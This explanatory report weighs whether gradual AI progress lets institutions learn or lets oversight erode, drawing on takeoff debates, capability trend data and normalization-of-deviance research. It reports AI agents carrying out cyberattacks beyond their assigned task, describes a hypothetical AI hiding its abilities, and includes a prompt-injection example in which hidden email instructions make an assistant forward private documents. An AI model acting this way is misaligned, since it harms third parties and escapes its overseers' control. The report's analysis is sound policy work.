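# Whether gradual AI progress produces institutional learning or normalization and capture

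## What the question is, and how speed could matter

Many people who think about AI policy assume that slower AI progress would leave institutions better prepared. If AI systems become more capable in small steps over many years, governments can see what problems the early systems cause, write rules, hire inspectors and fix what does not work before anyone builds a system that could do grave damage. On this view, the main danger is a sudden jump in capability, because institutions would have no chance to practise.

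Others dispute the assumption because time also lets people get used to a hazard. A company that has released ten models without a disaster may test the eleventh less carefully. The firms that a new rule would bind may also be richer and better connected by the time a legislature votes on it. A third group doubts that time makes much difference either way, because they think institutions change mainly after something has gone badly wrong. People who expect the same path of AI progress can therefore still disagree, since the dispute is largely about how organisations behave.

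The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Slower progress would ease the dilemma if evidence arrived at a rate that did not depend on the pace of AI progress, since officials would then know more at each level of capability. It would help much less if the evidence comes from using the systems, because delaying the systems would also delay the evidence.

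### The terms

Gradual progress, which many writers call slow takeoff, means that AI capability rises through many intermediate steps, each visible and in use before the next. People can therefore adjust as capability grows.

Oversight means the rules, inspections, tests and powers that let someone other than the team shipping a system check or stop it. In a restaurant, this would include a health inspector's power to close the kitchen but not the chef's tasting of his own soup, even if he judges it honestly.

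Institutional learning is a lasting change in an organisation's or government's rules or practice that follows from new evidence about a risk. For example, a town learns when it counts the collisions at a crossing and puts up a traffic light as a result. A week of extra police at the crossing would not qualify, because it does not last. A light put up to give a councillor's cousin the contract would not qualify either, even if it saved lives, because the decision did not follow from evidence about the risk.

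Erosion is the weakening of a standard, on paper or in practice, without new evidence that the risk has fallen. If the owners of a swimming pool go from three lifeguards to two because money is tight, their standard has eroded. If they had first made the deep end shallow, cutting a lifeguard could count as learning. Knowing whether a rule became looser or stricter is therefore not enough to identify erosion or learning.

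One route to erosion is normalization of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It means that people come to treat a breach of a safety norm as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. A driver might read messages at red lights, then in slow traffic, then on the motorway, taking each safe arrival as permission to take the next risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this can happen even when the people involved are competent and sincere, and it lists four conditions that contribute. Production pressure makes safety work look like friction. Managers read the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps bad news from those who could act on it. Overseers gradually become collaborators with the people they oversee.

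A shifting baseline, by contrast, is a matter of perception and can occur without anyone breaking a rule. People judge the present against recent experience, so they don't notice slow change over a long period. For example, an angler might call a lake well stocked because it holds as many fish as it did when he was twenty, though his grandfather would have called it nearly empty.

Regulatory capture is when an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense, as when a licensing board caps the number of taxis because taxi owners asked it to. Lobbying is any attempt to influence officials or lawmakers, and it may or may not lead to capture. A company is lobbying when it asks the United States Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Whether the resulting law counts as capture depends on whom it serves and how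 it came about.

Near misses and shocks come up often in this debate. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a lorry running a red light through an empty crossing. A shock is a harmful or frightening event large and clear enough to change the political agenda, such as a bridge collapse that puts other bridges in the news. People call a shock a warning shot when it comes before a worse one.

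The definitions are harder to apply than to state, as safety frameworks show. These are published policies in which AI developers state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they describe most risk management in the field as still voluntary. A company that revises its framework may have learned something or let a standard slip. Barkett and colleagues concede that such revisions, like the resignations of safety researchers, fit either reading, and that the full record of a normalization process exists only after the disaster. They offer a partial test over many revisions. Changes should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and moves by competitors if normalization is under way.

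### Smoothness and speed

Strictly, "gradual" describes the size of the steps and "slow" describes how long they take, but the phrase "slow takeoff" conflates the two. Capability could double every few months through a long series of public releases, which would be smooth and fast. It could also stand still for eight years and then leap within a week, which would be slow on average but not smooth. The difference matters because smooth progress gives institutions warnings, as weaker systems fail in smaller ways first, while calendar time lets them respond, since a parliament needs time to sit, an agency to recruit and a court to hear a case. A smooth path that takes three years would give institutions many warnings but little time to act on them, so how reassuring gradual progress is depends on which of the two one is counting on.

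### What kind of progress the present record tests

The best public measures describe the years since 2023 as mostly smooth and very fast.

The first measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the top score has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the change of pace to April 2024 and puts the rates at about 8 points a year before and about 15 after. By either estimate, the top score has risen 14 or 15 points a year for about two years, roughly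 twice its earlier pace.

Epoch's table of record-holders also allows a rough check on smoothness. Thirteen reasoning models held the top score in turn between September 2024 and June 2026. The biggest step was the first, a six-point gain from o1-mini to o1. None of the eleven steps after that exceeded 3.2 points, and the longest wait for a new record was about three and a half months. The uncertainty range around each 2026 record is five to seven points wide, which is more than any of the steps between those records, so the individual steps are hard to tell from noise, although the overall climb is not.

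Scores from the autumn of 2026 may not fit the linear trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous high, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from 162.5 in June to only about 168 by then. They call the new score "just one data point", and Epoch changed its scoring method around the same time, though the change moved the scores of stronger models by only about a point on average. A steady 14 to 15 points a year is a fair description of the two years to the summer of 2026, but it may already be too low for the current pace.

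An easier measure to picture is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the agent should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. That is an eightfold increase each year. At that rate, a safety rule that took two years from first draft to legal force would apply to systems that handle tasks 64 times as long as systems could when it was drafted.

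The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains unchecked. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

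The curve can also look smooth partly because of the chart's scale, on which equal distances are not equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

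A more basic objection is that the tests overstate what models can do. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that performance on messy real work is far below the benchmark trends and that the gap is widening. He has a point about the level of performance, but OpenAI's own numbers suggest rapid improvement. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13%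 to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these self-reported estimates are anywhere near right, AI is improving faster than most legislatures act, even on Naam's view.

The case for smooth progress is also weak where it relies on AI being "visible and in use". Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the remaining evidence includes test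 scores, some of them for three internal models better than any the public had seen.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that one could argue from public models alone for a single step up and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the acceleration is plain once those unreleased models are included. A company may therefore experience smooth progress while everyone outside it, including regulators, sees larger steps later and can learn only from those.

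The years from 2023 to 2026 therefore test institutions under fast progress, made in small and mostly public steps, and are only partial evidence about slow progress. If oversight fell behind in those years, an optimist can reply that the period was too short, and the pace data don't refute this. Signs of erosion apply somewhat better to slow progress, but competition pushes companies to cut corners and might push less hard in a slower field. A test under slower progress may not come soon. Infobae reports that METR saw no major brake on progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding.

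### A small model of learning and erosion

The simple arithmetic model below helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerously capable at the end of some period, and that safety then requires 100 units of oversight. Institutions start with none, and slower progress makes the period longer.

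In the steady case, institutions learn over time as agencies hire and inspectors gain experience. They gain 12 units a year and lose 4 to erosion, for a net gain of 8. In the incident case, institutions learn only from things that go wrong before AI reaches the dangerous level. They gain 60 units in total from these incidents, however long AI takes to reach that level, and again lose 4 units a year to erosion.

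| | Oversight after 5 years | Shortfall | Oversight after 10 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady case | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 | 120 − 40 = 80 | 20 |
| Incident case | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 80 |

Doubling the time from five years to ten cuts the shortfall by two thirds if learning is steady, but raises it by a third if learning comes from incidents. In the incident case, the number of lessons stays the same and people have five more years to forget them.

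The two rows agree in the five-year column. If the incidents fall evenly over five years, they produce 12 units of learning a year, the same as steady learning, so an observer who tracked the total each year could not tell the two cases apart. The rows differ only when progress is slower. Using 2023 to 2026 as evidence has the same problem. To find out which case is closer to the truth, one has to look at what prompted each change in the rules, because the total amount of oversight will not show this.

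Real institutions presumably learn in both ways. Let *a* be the learning that comes with each year, *E* the total learning from incidents, *e* the yearly erosion and *T* the number of years. Then

shortfall = 100 − *E* − (*a* − *e*) × *T*.

More time helps when *a* is larger than *e* and hurts when it is smaller. Incidents affect the size of the shortfall, but not whether delay shrinks or increases it. In a mixed case, suppose incidents contribute 45 units and the calendar adds 3 a year. If erosion takes 4 units a year, going from five years to ten raises the shortfall from 60 to 65. If erosion takes only 2, the same delay lowers it from 50 to 45. A modest difference in how fast standards slip can therefore determine whether slowing down helps, which suggests that people who want more time should care a great deal about erosion.

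The model is crude, and some of its omissions could change the answer. It fixes the requirement at 100 units, but over a longer period the requirement might rise if AI spreads into more of the economy, or fall if researchers find better ways to check what a system will do. The model also assumes that institutions lose the same number of units to erosion each year. If they instead lose a fixed share of what they have built, say 15% a year, then institutions that learn 12 units a year will level off at 80 and never reach 100.

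The incident case generously assumes that institutions can absorb lessons as fast as events supply them. If they can absorb at most 8 units a year, they gain 40 units and lose 20 over five years, or gain the full 60 and lose 40 over ten. The shortfall is 80 either way, so delay makes no difference. Erosion may also depend on events, stopping for a while after a scare and speeding up when nothing happens. In that case, spreading the same incidents over a longer period would lengthen the quiet stretches in which standards slip fastest.

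The arithmetic also leaves out the harm that incidents do and the influence of regulated companies, which may grow with each profitable year and increase erosion. It takes the length of the period as given, regardless of what determines it. Progress might slow because governments had already built enough oversight to slow it, or because investors ran short of money. Even if the longer period lasted the same time in both cases, institutions would enter it in very different condition.

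## The case that gradual progress gives institutions time to learn

The best-known foundation for the optimistic view is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people) first. That version, he argued, will already transform the economy.

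Christiano tied this to a falsifiable forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump. Under this forecast, growth would rise from about 3% a year to about 19% for four years before it reached 100%, a change that finance ministries would notice.

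Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change to the brain led to language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so it left easy improvements unused. A company that could make its product ten times better with a small change would do so at once, leaving few large gains for a later system to make in a single step. This is a good answer for improvements that companies know how to look for, but a weaker one for those they don't. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

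If Christiano is right, governments will see that something enormous is happening before it becomes catastrophic. Researchers will be able to test systems slightly below human level, and nobody will have to get every detail right in advance. Astral Codex Ten adds that the process would also be muddled and hard to control, since ordinary political and economic competition would decide most of it. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years and thought people could easily fail to use those years well unless they prepared.

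Smooth progress could even lead to advanced AI sooner than a jump would, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out. Useful intermediate systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so the same systems that give institutions warning also shorten the time to act on it.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) builds on the same premise, committing the company to releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use, a practice now known as iterative deployment. The company observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and policymakers time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were fairly low. It would also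 reduce the number of situations in which the world had only "one shot to get it right".

Christiano expected technology and markets to produce intermediate systems. OpenAI's policy is to let the public use such systems, so that people outside the company can learn from them too.

OpenAI restated the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once seen AGI as a single moment to rehearse for, so it treated GPT-2, its 2019 language model, with more caution than the model's power warranted. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems and concluded that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

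In the 2023 document, OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. It expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Learning by release is most likely to stop working in those circumstances.

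*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs OpenAI's case for building the intermediate systems now instead of waiting to gain more time. The paper is by two outsiders, neither of whom fully accepts that case. The argument is that a year with powerful but manageable systems is probably worth more than a year without them, because researchers can experiment on real systems, regulators can respond to something that exists, and the public gets practice. Early delay might also create a "compute overhang", a stock of chips large enough to let a developer skip several steps once the delay ends.

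No one knows how much more valuable the later time would be. One reader of the post estimated that pausing for six months now would mean losing three months later, so a pause would be worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought they were ten times as valuable for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In the model from the previous section, this would mean that *a*, the learning that comes with each year, starts low and rises as systems improve. The timing of the extra years would then matter as much as their number.

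Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford, had earlier argued that people with any influence over takeoff speed should generally push for a slow takeoff, because it would probably allow much more safety work. Their argument required only that there be much more time, not that all of it be used well. A reader of the post on OpenAI's strategy objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies cannot simply choose it.

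### Leverage at deployment

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. By resilience they mean the ability to absorb and respond to harms that nobody foresaw. They compare AI to electricity and do not think it is trivial.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long series of steps separates a new capability from its effects on society. They argue that companies, professions and governments can intervene at each step and so need not worry as much about how fast capabilities grow.

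Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk illustrate the steps with software. Researchers develop language models, a company turns one into an AI code editor, and individuals start making simple apps with it. The last step is adaptation, and his example is "extreme personalization". Better models speed up the first step, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and perhaps wait for a change in the law.

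Christiano's argument would fail if a dangerous system appeared without weaker versions before it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on smooth growth in capabilities, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. The rapid progress since 2023 is therefore not evidence against it, and any evidence would have to come from how quickly people change what they do with AI.

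Their own figures on this predate 2026 and are mixed. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But the guide also reports that GPT-5, which selects a suitable model automatically, dramatically increased the use of reasoning models. At least one barrier to diffusion was that users had to choose a model from a menu. OpenAI removed that barrier in a single release, but others, such as malpractice law, should last longer.

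Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that people have less time to adapt to AI than they had with the internet. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to learn how to use the internet. A new AI capability now reaches millions of users at once, and each must decide how to respond. They don't expect anyone to foresee the results, and note that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the following years with remarkable accuracy but largely misjudged its social effects. On this view, institutions will have to learn after the fact, and slow diffusion keeps the resulting harm bearable.

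In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observes that being the first to develop an AI capability is expensive, but the cost of catching up then falls. She calls the time between the first system with a capability and its spread to everyone else an "adaptation buffer". If a leading company finds that its newest model can discover serious flaws in banking software, for example, banks have until cheap models can do the same to repair their systems. They can prepare before anyone has been harmed, provided the company tells them and nobody who would misuse the leading model gets access to it.

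Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), identify three ways a society could use such an interval. It can make a harmful use less likely, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. In the banks' case, this might mean prosecuting attackers, patching the software and keeping backups. None of these measures requires control over the model, so they appeal to anyone who doubts that such control will last.

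### The chain and its assumptions

Most of these arguments rest on the same account of how institutions learn. Companies release weak systems, which cause small harms. Someone works out the causes, someone with authority revises the rules, and the revised rules are still in force when stronger systems arrive. Chatbots that flatter their users are a useful test case because Narayanan and Kapoor cite the resulting "AI psychosis" as a harm that surprised most observers.

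Institutions can start learning from weak AI systems only if people outside the company can use them. Christiano expects companies to release these systems because they make money, and OpenAI made releasing them a policy. Either the profit motive or the policy could lapse if a company came to value a system more for its own research than for sale.

For institutions to learn from a weak system, it must fail in the same way as a strong one would, only less badly, and people must be able to notice. Flattery probably meets both conditions, since users can save the conversations and a cleverer chatbot could flatter more effectively. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky worries about an AI that wants to do harm but judges itself too weak to succeed. It would behave well and perhaps hide its abilities until it was strong enough. Institutions would then learn nothing about the danger from years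 without an incident.

Finding the cause takes access and someone with a reason to look. A family can see that a conversation with a chatbot went badly wrong, but not whether the chatbot's training rewarded flattery. Companies publish long reports on their models, but Anthropic's chief executive has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark highlighted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

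An institution can know about a problem and still lack the power to revise its rules, or fail to finish revising them before they are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of not modernising are now plain.

Finally, the revision has to stay in force and remain suited to newer systems. A duty to test chatbots for flattery would help little if regulators stopped enforcing it in a year with few incidents, or if later systems flattered in ways the test could not detect. Optimists can point to aviation, where lessons have lasted, though aircraft designs change far more slowly than AI models.

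Gradual progress matters to this argument because it allows several attempts at learning, while a sudden jump might allow none. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 80% of the time. A given harm then leads to a lasting rule only about a third of the time, but if five similar harms occur, the chance that at least one leads to a lasting rule is about 86%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If a link fails for a standing reason, such as the lack of any agency with the power to act, it will fail all five times.

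### What the 2026 calls want time for

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for more time than gradual progress seemed likely to give them. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The request is for the ability to gain time later, and people can sign it without agreeing on when to slow down or what to do in the meantime.

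Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. His two reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, hitting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that, within six to twelve months, more powerful agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was using a smaller failure to learn about a larger one, as optimists hope people will.

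Amodei believes that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. He also wants time for testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more careful operations. Most of this is work for the companies' own staff, but he also proposes that each company give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek wider coordination.

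In 2023, OpenAI wanted time for policymakers and the public to catch up. Amodei's plan relies more on engineers, partly because he doubts that governments can move fast enough. In June, he wrote of the need to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", and in a September essay he argued that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislation was under way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the essay's direction, and OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. In November, Amodei (2026) gave governments a larger role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for legislation and arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

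Others who want a slowdown doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He and Amodei agree that time helps but differ on how much researchers can learn in a year, which determines whether one country could gain enough time by itself.

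### Whether the lessons carry over

Amodei argues for acting now but concedes that researchers could learn little about alignment risks from earlier models. He did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He now explains that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Ball reports that Amodei compared studying their alignment risks to trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, Amodei calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

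If Amodei is right about 2023, a good part of the gradual path came too early to teach anyone much about the gravest risks. He may also be right that the models of 2026 are different, but the argument doesn't rule out that an engineer in 2029 will say about them what Amodei says about GPT-4.

Smooth progress does not guarantee that institutions will learn in time. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same throughout, yet watching the early years would have been poor preparation for the last. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he calls the best practice that Anthropic holds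 up to the industry "woefully inadequate".

One reply is that a lesson only has to carry over to the next system. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that people can study the mediocre AI first. The reconstruction of OpenAI's case adds that developers can use each generation of models to help align the next, as long as the steps are small. For this to work, developers need enough time at each step to check whether their methods are still effective. They also need to be able to detect failures, which is harder if more capable systems are harder to monitor.

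Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside it, and that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A doctor who relies on a chatbot still faces malpractice liability, a professional code and medical device regulation, whichever model the chatbot uses. Some of what a hospital learns about supervising such tools is knowledge about hospitals, which should remain useful when the model changes.

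This is the more convincing reply for harms that reach people through hospitals, banks and employers. It is weaker for agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which did not need any such institution to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and a year later Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a self-improving AI would meet bottlenecks it could not design its way around, so institutions would still have time to respond.

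## The case that gradual progress weakens oversight

Pessimists can accept that gradual progress gives institutions more time. They doubt that institutions would use it to get better at oversight, because the same years also change how people see the risk and what it would cost them to act. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. People find slow change hard to notice, so a risk that grows a little each year may never prompt a decision.
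2. When people use AI for a long time without a disaster, they take this as proof that it is safe and relax their precautions.
3. Meanwhile, customers come to depend on AI and investors put more money into it, so stopping or restricting it costs more each year.
4. The industry also gains money, allies and expertise, which give it more ways to influence its overseers.
5. Oversight may therefore be weakest when AI systems are most capable.

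The first two premises concern what people believe, and the next two what they can do. Even an official who saw the danger early might find that acting on it had become too expensive, or that the companies had already won over her minister.

The conclusion also requires that these effects outweigh whatever institutions learn in the meantime, an assumption the list leaves out. In the model from the first section, pessimists think that the yearly erosion, *e*, is or will become larger than the yearly learning, *a*.

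The claim that oversight weakens could mean that it becomes weaker than it used to be, or that it improves more slowly than AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them the "capability–control gap". They point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A town that doubles its fire brigade while its population triples may still put out every fire. Pessimists therefore have to show that oversight falls short of what the systems require, which is harder than showing that it improves more slowly than AI.

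### Drift inside the companies

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that AI developers are already drifting. They take their four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They then look for each mechanism in AI companies.

The first is production pressure. A few companies compete to release the best model, and rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA. An engineer who wants to delay a release has to show that the model is dangerous, when the people who want to release it should have to show that it is safe.

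Barkett and colleagues warn that iterative deployment repeats NASA's mistake if each new stage goes ahead by default and only evidence of failure can stop it. They would require positive evidence of safety at every stage and give the power to halt to people who do not answer to those releasing the system. A company could describe its policy in the same words whether it required evidence of safety to proceed or evidence of failure to stop.

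The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. Companies test models on benchmarks, release those that do well, and take an uneventful release as confirmation that both the model and the tests were sound. The model may still have faults that nobody designed the tests to find. Each uneventful release also makes it harder to argue for stricter precautions with the next model, even though it can do more.

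Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which is a little too strong, since uneventful use is some evidence of safety. If a system has completed 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, and each task carries the same independent chance of such a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 0.3%. That risk might be acceptable for a few uses, but over a million tasks, a 0.3% chance would mean about 3,000 serious failures. The calculation also does not apply to a new model, or to conditions that never arose in the first 1,000 tasks.

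Safety researchers, product managers and executives have different incentives and see different information, so a warning may not reach the person who could act on it, even if no one hides it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, may also document a serious problem but have no authority to change the release. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers were putting products first. Unhappy employees are more likely to resign, so these accounts are better evidence that some warnings were ineffective than that most were.

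Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of independent oversight may be the most advanced of the four. People learn to judge the most capable systems largely by building them, so outside evaluators fall further behind each year. AI companies also write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

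"Erosion" is an odd word for this, because AI companies have never faced much independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic. They mostly describe a failure to build oversight, which in the model means a low *a* rather than a high *e*. A government that has never hired inspectors needs a budget and a law, while one whose inspectors have grown too friendly with the companies might need to rotate them.

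It is similarly difficult to call anything "deviance" in a field that has no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because practices that would look reckless in a mature industry become the standard. They may be right, but the lack of a settled standard also makes their claim harder to test.

The historical cases cannot show how likely AI companies are to end in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the dynamics work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This supports the claim that the dynamics are common, but it also means that finding them in an AI company is only weak evidence about its chance of catastrophe, since many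 hospitals and railways presumably share them and go years without one.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates why Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence also fits companies that are learning. They cite it to show that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but OpenAI also paused some training that summer, which a company that had come to see such incidents as normal would be unlikely to do. The pause lasted about two weeks and could be the start of a lasting change or a brief interruption in a gradual normalization of risk.

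Proponents also acknowledge that the theory comes from physical engineering, where an investigator can inspect a worn seal and measure the damage. With AI, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign or just how the system normally behaves. They think this strengthens their concern, because people cannot correct problems they don't recognise, but the same difficulty also weakens their evidence.

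### An example from software security

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described a narrower case of the same process in a 2025 essay on prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant that can read and send email might receive a message with hidden instructions to forward private documents to a stranger.

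In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes an essay by Rehberger, who argues that nobody can count on a language model to follow its instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies still let models take consequential actions after reading untrusted material. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time the companies relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time". They mistake the lack of a successful attack for security.

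An absence of incidents is particularly poor evidence of security here because attackers choose when to strike. They have little reason to target an assistant that can only summarise newsletters, but much more once it can move money. If nobody has tried to fool the system, its record is almost no guide to what will happen when somebody does. Willison wonders whether anyone will care before an attack causes real economic harm.

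Some checks can reasonably be dropped, though. If an assistant files newsletters into a folder, asking the user to approve each one protects nobody. It is worrying when a company also stops requiring approval for payments because the assistant handled newsletters well.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The premise that stopping becomes more expensive has an older source. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when people do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they do, controlling it has become expensive and slow. His own wording, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

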